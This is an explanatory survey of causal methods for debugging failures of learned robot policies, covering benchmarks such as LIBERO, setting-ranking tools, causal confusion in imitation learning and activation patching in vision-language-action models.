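# Causal Debugging of Learned Robot and Control Policies

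## Learned robot policies and what counts as a cause of failure

In causal debugging, an investigator tries to find out why a robot failed by changing one thing, running the robot again and checking whether the failure goes away. The investigator can change a physical setting, a camera image or a number inside the neural network that controls the robot. An engineer can look for a mistake in hand-written control code by reading its rules. But a robot that learned its behaviour from data runs on a network with a few thousand to several billion weights, none of them labelled with a rule such as "close the gripper now". Researchers have borrowed most of their tools for looking inside such networks from work on language models, where one pass through the network gives one output, whereas a robot acts repeatedly and each action changes what its cameras record next.

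### A gripper that closes short of the bowl

A robot arm is told to pick up a black bowl and place it on a plate. The arm comes down, but the gripper closes a few centimetres short of the bowl and grasps nothing. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses this failure to show how little an onlooker can learn from watching the robot.

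A policy is the trained function that turns observations, and sometimes an instruction, into robot actions. For example, each observation for the policy *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) consists of two or three camera images, a command in words and the robot's current joint angles. An action is a motor command, such as one to move the hand slightly or close the gripper. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, from the initial state to success, failure or the time limit.

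Policy and world take turns. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, divide each step into two halves. In the first, the policy $\pi$ draws an action $a_t$ given the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $l$:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, l).$$

In the second, physics, written $P$, carries the scene from state $s_t$ to a new state $s_{t+1}$ that depends on the action:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

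The cameras then record the new state as the next observation, so the policy operates in a closed loop. If the hand drifts a centimetre too low at one step, the next image shows it there, and the policy has to act on an image that its training data may never have included.

To look for the cause of a failure, one must first define the failure. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) does this with a failure predicate, a yes-or-no rule that takes a whole rollout and returns 1 if the failure occurred. For a missed grasp of the bowl, the rule might return 1 whenever the gripper closes fully with no part of the bowl between its fingers. "The task failed" would be a worse rule because it also counts rollouts in which the arm grasped the bowl properly but dropped it on the way to the plate.

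At least four explanations fit the video of the closing gripper:

- A setting is wrong. Someone has knocked the camera since training, a joint sensor reports the hand in the wrong place, or commands reach the motors late.
- The policy misreads the image, so that its internal estimate of the bowl's position is off by a few centimetres.
- The decision to close comes too early. "Decision" is shorthand for an internal signal that precedes and drives the closing command. The position estimate may be perfectly good.
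- The movement is memorised. The arm travels to where the bowl stood in the training data and closes there, whatever the camera shows.

There is good evidence that the last of these happens. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene, the policy still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on air. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a policy that reliably put a can of soup into a basket, but dropped the soup on the floor when the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left.

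Each explanation calls for a different repair. A loose camera needs tightening, and retraining the network would waste money. The explanations can also form a chain, since a knocked camera may be the reason the policy misjudges the bowl's position. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop: vision, language, proprioception (the robot's readings of its own joints and hand position), the execution of actions, and the environment. This scheme covers wrong settings well, but a premature decision or a memorised movement arises inside the network, and an investigator who only changes inputs has to infer it from the policy's behaviour.

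### How policies produce their actions

The smallest policies are controllers trained for one robot and a narrow set of tasks. Some learn by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. Others learn by imitation. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines both objectives. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total of $g(s_t)$, where $g$ is 1 in states that satisfy the goal and 0 elsewhere. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, minimises the gap between the policy's action and the human demonstrator's action at every recorded step. The difference matters for debugging because a cloned policy can inherit a fault such as closing the gripper early from its demonstrators, whereas a reinforcement-learning policy has no demonstrators, and an odd movement may simply be one that earned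 reward.

Cloned policies suffer from compounding errors because small mistakes push the robot into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger ones. To address this problem, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues introduced ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023). ACT is tiny by current standards, with roughly 52 million parameters according to *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026) and 80 million in the version that Grant and colleagues tested. It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in a single pass. In the basic scheme, the policy outputs the next $k$ actions from one observation, and the robot executes them in order before the policy receives another observation. This cuts the number of decisions in a rollout by a factor of $k$, so errors have fewer chances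 to compound.

Chunks complicate the search for a cause because the command to close the fingers is usually computed several steps before they close. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a policy that, on a standard set of simulated tasks, predicts 16 steps at a time and executes eight of them before planning again. If the closing command is the seventh of those eight, the network computed it from an image taken before the first, when the hand was still some way above the bowl. ACT also has a smoother mode, in which the policy runs at every step and the robot executes a weighted average of the overlapping predictions. A closing command then depends on several earlier images.

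Larger policies start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the internet. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is such a network trained further to output robot actions. One design represents actions as tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The model in *OpenVLA* (2024) uses this design. It has seven billion parameters and takes one camera image and an instruction as input. Its action has seven dimensions, which *SCALE* (2026) lists as three for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA divides the range of each dimension into 256 bins and assigns each bin a token, overwriting the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary. The model then outputs seven tokens per step. The gripper command is always the seventh, which makes it easy to find when debugging.

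Other VLAs hand the last stage to an action expert, a separate network that generates motor commands from the vision-language model's representations. In π0 the vision-language model has three billion parameters and the action expert 300 million, and together they produce chunks of 50 actions. The expert works by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a movement. During training, the method mixes a demonstrated chunk $A$ with noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions,

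$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A,$$

and the network learns the direction $A - \epsilon$ that leads from the noise to the demonstration. At run time there is no demonstration. The expert starts from fresh noise at $\tau = 0$ and takes small steps along the direction $v$ that it has learned to predict from the current observation $o$,

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v(A^{\tau}, o),$$

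until it arrives at a finished chunk at $\tau = 1$. Black and colleagues use ten steps of size 0.1.

Two runs from the same observation can produce different movements if they start from different noise. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) points out that the initial noise determines the whole chunk of actions once the observation, the network's weights and the numerical procedure are fixed. Suppose an investigator edits something inside π0, reruns the task, and the gripper now reaches the bowl. The edit may have worked, or the second run may have started from more favorable noise. Using the same noise in both runs rules out the second explanation, at least for the first chunk. Otherwise, the investigator has to compare many runs to tell the effect of the edit from the effect of the noise.

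### The LIBERO benchmark

Much of the evidence on VLAs comes from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks that Liu and colleagues built to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations. Three suites of ten tasks each vary only the layout (LIBERO-Spatial), the objects (LIBERO-Object) or the goal (LIBERO-Goal). The other 100 tasks mix all three, and the ten longest form LIBERO-Long. In every LIBERO-Spatial task, the robot must put a bowl on a plate while another identical bowl sits elsewhere in the scene. The simulator declares success when a logical condition such as On(bowl, plate) becomes true, but it does not record why a condition stays false. Liu and colleagues note that manipulation draws on so many kinds of knowledge at once that the cause of a failure is hard to determine.

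High scores on LIBERO are weak evidence of competence. Zhou and colleagues observe that the test tasks repeat the training tasks with the objects barely visibly shifted. Policies that scored above 90% on the standard test did much worse when the researchers moved the objects further. OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, and π0's successor π0.5 scored 38% on its best suite. Chen and colleagues report a smaller drop. Their seven VLAs succeeded in 79 to 97% of undisturbed rollouts and in about 40 to 63% of disturbed ones. The results are compatible, since Chen and colleagues average over 22 kinds of disturbance, from camera blur to delayed commands, and moving the target object is not among them. A policy that had memorised its movements could do well on standard LIBERO and would fail when the objects were moved further, as the policies tested by Zhou and colleagues did.

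### Observing and intervening

In almost every successful rollout, several things happen together as the gripper nears the bowl. The hand gets lower, the bowl fills more of the wrist camera's image, a certain number of steps has gone by, and some signal inside the network rises just before the fingers close. Because these happen together, even a recording of a hundred such rollouts cannot show which of them makes the gripper close. To find out, the investigator has to intervene by setting one of them to a chosen value, letting the rest of the system respond, and seeing what the gripper does.

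A policy may also encode information that it doesn't use. Researchers often look for encoded information with a probe, a small model trained to predict some fact from the network's activations, which are the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next. If a probe can recover the bowl's position to within a few millimetres, the network encodes that position, but the command to close the hand may depend only on something else, such as the hand's height. If a linear probe fails, the network may still encode the position in a nonlinear form.

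Grant and colleagues found a clear case of the gap in real policies. Probes could easily read the instruction from the activations of every VLA they tested, on both LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal. Yet when they gave OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant of OpenVLA, an empty instruction, its success rate fell only from 99% to 96% on LIBERO-Object, compared with a fall from 99% to 12% on LIBERO-Goal. Success depended heavily on the instruction only in LIBERO-Goal because all its tasks share one scene, whereas in LIBERO-Object the scene reveals the task.

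Ko illustrates this with an invented robot that drives towards a person. An internal hazard signal switches on as soon as the person comes into view, but a second component blocks it from reaching the brakes. A probe would correctly show that the robot had registered the hazard, yet the robot would still come dangerously close. Ko designed the example to behave this way and ran no experiment on a real policy, but it does show that a probe can succeed even when the robot fails to brake.

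### The basic interventions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first framework for steering VLAs through their internal activations. They say that advances in language-model research motivated it. Activation patching, ablation and sparse autoencoders also come from language-model research.

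Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run, the recipient, with the activation recorded at the same place in another run, the donor, and then lets the rest of the network compute as usual. In the gripper example, the donor could be a rollout in which the arm grasped the bowl. If copying one layer's activation from that rollout keeps the gripper open for longer, the layer carries information that affects when the gripper closes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies the technique to changes in wording, and *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses it to trace how images and instructions reach the action expert.

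Ablation removes or neutralises part of the network, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average value, to find out what depends on it. If an ablation stops the gripper from closing early only because the gripper no longer closes at all, it has not located the fault.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, breaks an activation into parts that a person may be able to name. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions,

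$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each direction $u_i$ is a feature, and $\alpha_i$ is that feature's strength at the current step. Training penalises the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ and also the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Ahmed and colleagues name a feature only if a particular fact, such as "the gripper closes next", holds almost every time the feature is on. Suppose that feature comes on while the one for "gripper near the bowl" stays off. Their method then reports an early decision to close, as opposed to a poor estimate of where the bowl is.

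A feature's name shows only that the feature and the fact it describes occur together. Clamping tests whether the policy acts through the feature, by holding it at a fixed strength while the policy runs. If holding the "gripper closes next" feature at zero until the hand arrives lets the arm pick up the bowl, there is a much stronger case that the policy failed by deciding too early to close the gripper. Patching and clamping both risk putting the network into a state that no real sequence of images would produce.

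### General causes and the cause of one failure

An investigator can ask what a component does on average, or what caused one particular failure. Ko calls these general and singular causal questions, and argues that interpretability research mostly answers the general kind, while an accident report needs an answer to the singular kind. Clamping a feature over a hundred rollouts may show that it tends to close the gripper. But in the rollout under investigation, that feature may have behaved normally, and a knocked camera may have caused the failure. Conversely, a component that hardly affects the average success rate may have determined the outcome of this attempt.

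To answer the general question, the investigator runs many rollouts with and without the intervention, from varied starting positions, and compares the failure rates. The singular question requires replaying the same attempt with only one thing changed. Ko's formal definition of a singular cause also covers cases where a backup component would have produced the same failure. It assumes a deterministic simulator that can restore the initial state, the instruction and the random seed. An exact replay is impossible on a physical robot because the bowl never goes back to quite the same spot, and the light and joint friction change between attempts.

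## Changing the robot's settings, the scene and the policy's inputs

An engineer can tighten a camera, slow the robot down, move the bowl or cover part of an image without changing the network's weights, and can do most of these things to a physical robot between two attempts. Such changes are therefore a sensible place to start looking for a cause, but a robot can have too many settings for anyone to try every combination. *CARE* (Hossen, Kharade and colleagues, 2023) mentions more than 220 listed parameters for the navigation software in ROS, a widely used collection of robot software, and 622 for Arducopter, which flies drones.

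### Ranking settings by their effect

A wrong setting can look like a bad decision by the robot. Hossen and colleagues describe a robot that drives at half a metre per second while its sensor sends data once a second. The data can be a second old when they reach the robot's map of obstacles, and the robot has moved half a metre in that time, so it stops half a metre from its target.

Comparing good runs with bad ones does not reliably reveal such a setting. In one navigation test, missions in which the path planner failed more often were also more likely to succeed. Obstacles along the route affected both planner failures and mission success. Once the researchers accounted for the obstacles, missions with more planner failures were less likely to succeed.

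CARE, short for Causal Robotics Debugging, tries to avoid this mistake in three phases. The first phase learns a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. The data came from 400 missions in which a simulated Husky, a wheeled robot, was sent to five target locations, with settings chosen at random for each mission. The graph's three layers are the settings, intermediate measurements such as the distance travelled or the number of times the planner had to find a new path, and the outcomes, energy use and mission success. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It first deletes links that make no sense, such as one setting causing another, and then links between variables that are statistically independent once other variables are held fixed. If a remaining link has no clear direction, the algorithm checks whether a simple hidden common cause could account for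 it. If not, it picks the direction that needs less random noise to explain the data.

In the second phase, CARE traces paths backwards from an outcome until it reaches a setting. For example, it might trace energy use back to the distance travelled, and then to a planner setting.

The third phase ranks the paths by average causal effect. For a link from $V_1$ to $V_2$, let $\mu(x)$ be the average of $V_2$ when an intervention, written $do(V_1 = x)$, sets $V_1$ to $x$. The formula is then

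$$\mathrm{ACE}(V_2, V_1) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x,\,y} \big( \mu(y) - \mu(x) \big),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are permitted values of $V_1$ and $N$ is the number of such values. Read literally, the sum cancels to zero because every difference appears once in each direction. It makes sense only if each pair counts once, or if one adds up the sizes of the differences. A path's score is the average over its links, and the settings on the highest-scoring paths are the suspects.

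Some links in a path have better evidence than others. The researchers chose the settings at random, so the effect of a setting on the distance travelled comes from an experiment. But they did not set the distance directly, so the estimate of its effect on energy use is right only if the learned graph is right.

To check the ranking, Hossen and colleagues varied two settings from the top rank over 50 runs, left everything else at its default, and then did the same for the third and fourth ranks. They left out the second rank because its score was too close to its neighbours'. On a physical Husky, the variance in energy use was 64 for the top rank, 27 for the third and 12 for the fourth. The variances for mission success were much closer together, at 2.5, 2.2 and 1.6, so the ranking is more convincing for energy than for failed missions. The researchers also compiled 20 faults with known causes,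 on which CARE returned 13 false causes and an older method that ranks settings by correlation returned 116.

Hossen and colleagues also used the graph they learned on the simulated Husky to diagnose a physical Turtlebot 3, a much smaller robot. Accuracy was 8% lower, precision 4% lower and recall 6% lower than on the simulated Husky. Adding runs from the Turtlebot reduced the error. This is encouraging because simulated missions are easier to run than physical ones, which need supervision. However, both robots ran conventional navigation software. A learned policy may react to a slower sensor in ways that depend on its training data, and two policies on the same robot may react differently.

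### Finding the nearest setting that would have worked

CARE ranks settings by their average effect. After a single failure, an operator would often rather know what should have been different that time. In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) answer this question for a robot that drops one five-centimetre cube onto another.

They simulated 20,000 drops with random sideways offsets, drop heights and cube colours. Since chance alone decided these values, no hidden common cause could link an offset to the outcome. They learned a causal Bayesian network from the data, which is a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The offsets and the height affected whether the cube stayed on, but the colours did not. The table for the outcome divides each offset into five intervals and the height into seven, and gives a probability of success for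 every combination.

When a drop fails, the method looks up its combination and tries every combination that differs from it by one interval, then by two, and so on, until it finds one with a predicted success rate above 80%. The difference between this combination and the failed one is the explanation. In one example, a cube dropped from 5 cm and 1.5 cm off-centre had a predicted success rate of 58%. Lowering the drop by one interval raised the predicted rate to 91%, so the explanation was that the robot had dropped the cube from too high.

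Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro point out that moving the cube one interval closer to the centre would also have worked, and that the search order determines which explanation the method returns. The failure may also have been bad luck, since the model gave the drop a better than even chance of succeeding. The method is useful to an operator because it finds a small change that would probably have prevented the failure, but there can be several such changes.

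Two physical robots then made 180 drops each. The success rates predicted from simulation matched the observed rates with a score of 71% for one robot and 69% for the other. The largest mismatch came at greater heights, where real cubes fell off more often than simulated ones. The trials did not test whether the proposed corrections would have made the failed drops succeed.

In a follow-up, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) tested corrections by using the model to adjust each placement before the drop. In simulation, the failure rate for a single cube fell from 74% to 1.9%. But the model also predicted failure for about 42% of the placements that would have succeeded.

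When a robot stacks a tower, the cause of a collapse can come well before the collapse itself. The researchers simulated stacking three cubes on a base and trained one network on all three placements together. Corrections from this network cut the failure rate from 81% to 20%. A simpler network, trained only on the first placement and applied three times, did slightly better at 18% with a twentieth of the data. But only the network trained on all three placements could trace a late collapse to an earlier placement. It correctly identified the first cube's placement as the cause in one example that the researchers repeated on a real robot, where the cube sat too far to the left. The tower stayed up after that placement in all three trials, then fell after the second cube in one trial and after the third in the other two.

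Both approaches learn from failures as well as successes, whereas *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz, 2026) uses only successes. In the paper's simulation, a robot carries a milk carton from a kitchen counter to a dining table. A plan consists of five choices: two coordinates for where the robot stands at the counter, two for where it stands at the table, and which arm it uses. Before the robot moves, a separate tester accepts or rejects the plan. If the plan is rejected, the causal circuit identifies one of the five choices as the likely cause and suggests a better value for it, instead of drawing another plan at random, as is usual.

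The researchers fitted a probability model to 1,742 successful runs. The model divides the space of plans into boxes, each with its own simple distribution. For a rejected plan with value $\hat{x}_i$ for choice $i$, the circuit computes

$$\rho_i = \int_{\hat{x}_i - \epsilon}^{\hat{x}_i + \epsilon} p^{\mathrm{do}}(x_i)\, dx_i,$$

the probability that the model assigns to a narrow interval around that value. The choice with the lowest $\rho_i$ counts as the main cause. For the next attempt, the robot draws this choice from the most probable region and draws the other four to go with it. If the corrected plan fails too, the system drops the correction and returns to ordinary sampling.

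Because the circuit weights each region by how often successful runs fell into it, $p^{\mathrm{do}}(x_i)$ is just the distribution of choice $i$ among the successes. It does not measure the effect of an intervention, although the superscript "do" suggests one. A low $\rho_i$ therefore means that the value is unusual, which does not always make it harmful. If successful runs rarely used the left arm, that choice would look suspicious even in a plan that the tester rejected because the robot stood too close to a wall.

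The circuit has a useful safeguard: it withholds advice on plans outside its data. Its boxes have hard edges, so a value beyond anything in the training runs gets a probability of exactly zero, whereas many probability models give every value at least a little. When this happens for all five choices, the system reports that the plan lies outside its data and suggests no correction. The rule is fairly narrow, because a plan with only one value out of range still receives a correction, and a new combination of individually familiar values does not trigger it.

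Vasantakumaar and colleagues compared the circuit with blind resampling over 5,000 iterations. With a good probability model, failures were rare, and the circuit reduced failed attempts from 97 to 87 (10.3%). With a deliberately degraded model, it reduced them from 4,280 to 2,674 (37%) and cut the average recovery time from 36 seconds to 16. So the diagnosis works better than blind resampling, at least on this one simulated task. A comparison with a rule that corrects a choice at random would show how much of the gain comes from correcting the right choice.

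### Inputs that accompany the right action

A policy trained by imitation can fail even when every setting is correct, because it has learned to rely on the wrong input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which a network learns to drive from images that show the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so in the training data the light is an excellent sign that the driver is braking, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that waits for the light does not start braking. The same network drives well when trained with the dashboard covered.

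This failure, which de Haan and colleagues call causal confusion or causal misidentification, is hard to catch before deployment. The lamp predicts braking as well in held-out demonstrations as in the training set, so the faulty policy does well on the usual test. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues with a simulated car. A policy given the car's recent path as an extra input predicted the expert's held-out actions better than one without it, but when the two policies drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

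The remedy follows from the difference between observing and intervening. If someone switched the lamp on by hand, the expert would not brake. A policy is safe from this kind of confusion if it depends only on inputs that would change the expert's action when somebody set them. With $n$ inputs, there are $2^n$ possible sets of true causes, and training a separate policy for each would take far too long. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained a single network that works with any set:

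$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]).$$

Here $X$ is the list of inputs and $G$ is a mask, a list of ones and zeros of the same length. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, so a zero in the mask hides the corresponding input. The network also receives the mask, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one whose value is zero. Training draws masks at random and minimises the average error over them.

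Next, an algorithm searches for the best mask by running the policy:

1. Give every input a weight $w_i$ of zero.
2. Draw a mask with probability proportional to $\exp\langle w, G\rangle$, so that inputs with high weights are more likely to stay visible.
3. Run the policy with this mask for a whole episode and record the total reward.
4. Fit the weights to all the masks and rewards so far by linear regression, and go back to step 2.

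After a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm returns the most probable mask. The regression makes the search practical, since 30 inputs allow about a billion masks. The regression assumes that each input adds a fixed amount to the reward, whichever others are visible, so two inputs that help only in combination could receive misleading weights. However, the algorithm scores each mask on a complete episode, so the scores include the effects of the policy's actions on its later inputs.

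The researchers tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They deliberately introduced the confusion by adding the previous action to the policy's inputs. In the games, this action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the policy that received the number imitated held-out demonstrations better than the policy without it, but scored worse when it played. On the control tasks, the search found the correct mask and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. On one of them, a competing method that also learns by acting in the environment needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well. In two of the games, the policy found by the search matched one that had never received the number, and in the third it closed part of the gap.

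Another version queried the expert in situations where the masked policies disagreed most. It worked on the control tasks but failed on the games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

The method needs each input to represent one thing. Images don't meet this requirement, so for the games the researchers first trained another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers that were as independent as possible. When they mixed the inputs of one control task so that each number combined all of them, the result got worse, from −137 to −145 with episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They acknowledge that they validated the remedy only in simple settings with a deliberately introduced fault.

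### Copying the last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that the misleading input is very often the policy's own previous action, which it can work out from the last few frames. Their example is a car that waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action never sets off on the road, but its error on this demonstration is tiny because it gets only one step wrong, the one where the driver moves from the brake to the throttle.

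To look for such copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. On all six simulated robots they tested, the cloned policy was easier to predict than the expert. For the one-legged Hopper, the prediction error for the cloned policy was about an eighth of that for the expert. The more predictable a cloned policy was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. One walker fell because its right knee stayed straight when it should have bent, and some cloned policies for a running robot never got it moving. Copying would produce failures like these, but the correlation with reward does not show that copying caused all the lost reward.

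Their remedy adds a second network during training that tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy learns features that make this difficult. The right action is often the same as the previous one, so removing all information about the previous action would harm the policy. The second network is therefore also given the correct current action, so that training doesn't push the policy to discard information that the two actions share. Wen and colleagues report significant improvements over ordinary imitation. Unlike the mask search, their method requires no episodes in the environment, but the designer has to know in advance that the previous action is causing the problem.

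*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that works without this knowledge, rewards or expert queries. It relies on the fact that an engineer can usually choose how an episode begins. Suppose the engineer sets a car's starting position and speed at random before each demonstration. If an input such as the distance to the next car influences the driver, some part of the starting state must be statistically related both to that input and to an action soon afterwards. The method tests every input for such a relation and masks those that have none. The brake lamp at the first step is unrelated to the random starting position, so the method masks it.

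Choosing the starting state at random matters because otherwise an unknown factor could affect both the lamp and the car's position, and the lamp would pass the test. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, their method never masks an input that truly influences the expert. The expert must follow the same rules throughout the episode, react within a known number of steps, and respond only to inputs that reflect the physical state. The proof also assumes that the statistical tests give the right answer, which they do only with enough demonstrations. The method is not guaranteed to mask every misleading input. The experiments cover two small systems, a pole balancing on a cart and a two-jointed arm.

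These methods predate the current large VLAs, and masking individual inputs is harder with several camera images of thousands of pixels each. The underlying problem seems to persist, however. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2025 in which VLAs directed most of their attention to the background, and others in which their actions changed little when the images were completely masked. The policy that reached for a missing bottle of salad dressing behaved similarly. A policy like π0 at least avoids the most obvious route to copying, since it receives only the current images and joint angles and no earlier frames.

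### Blurring parts of the image

Zhang and colleagues propose to measure which parts of an image a VLA relies on. Their Interventional Significance Score works on recorded episodes. At regular intervals, they give the policy the original images and note its action $a^*$. Then they give it $N$ altered versions of the same images. In each version, every region keeps its original content with probability $p$ and otherwise appears blurred. If $\hat{a}_j$ is the action for version $j$, the change in the action is $\delta_j = \lVert \hat{a}_j - a^* \rVert^2$, and the score of region $i$ is

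$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \delta_j\,(1 - m_{j,i}),$$

where $m_{j,i}$ is 1 if region $i$ stayed sharp in version $j$ and 0 if it was blurred. In other words, $S_i$ is roughly the average change in the action over all the versions in which region $i$ was blurred.

Each mask blurs many regions at once, so even a region the policy ignores gets a score above zero, because blurring the others changes the action. Only differences between scores are informative, and with few masks some of those differences will be due to chance.

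The formal definition of the score is slightly different, measuring how far the whole distribution of actions shifts when one region's representation is replaced with the average from the training data. Zhang and colleagues show that the squared change in the action is a valid stand-in if the policy's actions follow a Gaussian distribution with a fixed, equal spread in all directions. That assumption suits a policy trained to predict one best action, but the policy they tested, π0.5, generates actions by flow matching, which need not give a Gaussian distribution. The original and blurred runs must also start from the same noise.

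The second measure, the Nuisance Mass Ratio, condenses the scores into one number. Zhang and colleagues divide each image into the robot's arm and gripper, the objects and surfaces that the task requires, and everything else, such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects. They take the highest-scoring regions that together make up the top $k$% of the total score, a set $H_k$, and compute the share of them that falls into the third group, $\Omega_{\mathrm{nuis}}$:

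$$\mathrm{NMR}@k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|H_k \cap \Omega_{\mathrm{nuis}}|}{|H_k|}\right].$$

A ratio near zero means that the policy's most influential regions all belong to the robot or the task. People decide which regions count as relevant, and they will sometimes be wrong. For example, Zhang and colleagues count shadows as irrelevant, but the shadow under a gripper gives a fair indication of its height.

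They trained π0.5 on 3,600 episodes and measured its success in simulation on 41 tasks, 23 of which were new to the policy. Ten of the new tasks shared no objects or actions with the training tasks. Success rates were lower when the ratio was higher, with a correlation of −0.77 at $k = 10$, which would account for about 60% of the variation in success.

The result is promising for a measure that needs no new rollouts, but it probably overstates how well the ratio would predict success elsewhere. The researchers tested only one policy, and −0.77 is the strongest correlation among the five values of $k$ they tried. The correlation also combines familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so unfamiliarity may explain it. An unfamiliar task could make the policy's actions more sensitive to the background and also make the policy fail for other reasons. A more direct test would replace the background in both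 high-ratio and low-ratio tasks and check whether success changes more in the high-ratio ones.

### One input, several possible faults

Suppose an investigator applies the blur test to the policy whose gripper closes short of the bowl, and the highest scores fall on the bowl. This makes a memorised movement less likely, because a policy that ignored the bowl would hardly react to blurring it. The test cannot distinguish between the two remaining explanations inside the network, because the policy would depend on the image of the bowl whether it misjudged the bowl's position or judged it correctly but decided to close the gripper too early.

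Changes to the settings and the scene have the same limit. If the grasp works again after an engineer straightens the camera, the camera's angle made the difference. The engineer can stop there if the camera will stay in place. If the robot has to cope with cameras that move, the engineer also needs to find which part of the network turned a slightly different image into a bad grasp, and the repaired grasp doesn't show that. Masking works for an input the policy can do without, such as the brake lamp for a driving policy, but it doesn't help when the input is necessary, such as the view of the bowl for a policy that picks up bowls. Telling a misjudged position from an early decision requires changing the activations between the image and the motor command.

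## Swapping internal activations within one decision

Activation patching changes a policy's activations between the image and the motor command. The simplest version covers a single decision. The policy receives one observation and computes one action chunk, and the test stops before the robot moves, so the patch cannot affect later observations. Grant and colleagues instead patch at every step of a rollout, so each patched action also alters the next observation.

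### The procedure

Imagine a table with an apple on its left side and a banana on its right. When the instruction names the apple, the policy reaches left. To find out which part of the network determines the choice of object, an investigator can take these steps:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect. Here the camera images and joint angles are identical, but the recipient run gets the instruction "pick up the apple" and the donor run gets "pick up the banana".
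2. Run the policy on both inputs and record the activations. A VLA turns small patches of each image into tokens, just as it does with words, and every token has its own activation at every layer.
3. Run the recipient again, but overwrite one activation. For example, replace the activation for "apple" at layer 5 with the one for "banana" from the donor run. The rest of the network computes as usual.
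4. Compare the new action chunk with the recipient's original one.
5. Repeat this for other layers and tokens, for other pairs of objects, and with the roles of donor and recipient reversed.

All the runs in a comparison must start from the same noise. Repeating the comparison with several noise samples is also worthwhile, in case one is unusual.

The two inputs should be as similar as possible. If the donor run came from a different room with the hand at a different height, the copied activation could carry all of those differences. A changed action would then show that something in the activation mattered, but not which difference was responsible.

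### What is missing in a VLA

Goyal (2026), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, warns that researchers built these tools around properties that language models happen to have. Goyal lists seven such properties and finds that a VLA lacks two to six of them, depending on its design. The tools still produce plausible numbers when a property is missing, so the investigator gets no warning that the numbers' meaning has changed.

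Patching is easier to score when the model outputs a token that the investigator can check. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) applies patching to vision-language models that see, for instance, a blue strawberry, and measures how often the patch flips the top answer from "red" to "blue". A robot's action chunk has no such answer, because many slightly different paths lead to the apple, so the investigator has to decide how to measure a change in movement.

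A language model produces each output in a single forward pass, but a flow-matching policy runs its action expert several times to refine noise into a movement. *DiMaS* (2026) therefore indexes each activation in the expert by layer, token position and denoising step. MolmoBot, a VLA trained on simulated demonstrations, runs its vision-language model once per chunk of actions and its action expert ten times. So a patch in the vision-language model is applied once per chunk, while a patch in the expert could be applied in one of the ten passes or in all of them, and the results may differ.

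A language model has a single residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Its unembedding matrix converts the final state of that stream into a score for every word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers can apply the same matrix to an earlier layer to see which word scores highest there, a technique called the logit lens. A VLA with an action expert has two residual streams, and the expert outputs continuous movements, so it has no vocabulary into which its activations can be translated. OpenVLA does have one, because it outputs its actions as tokens.

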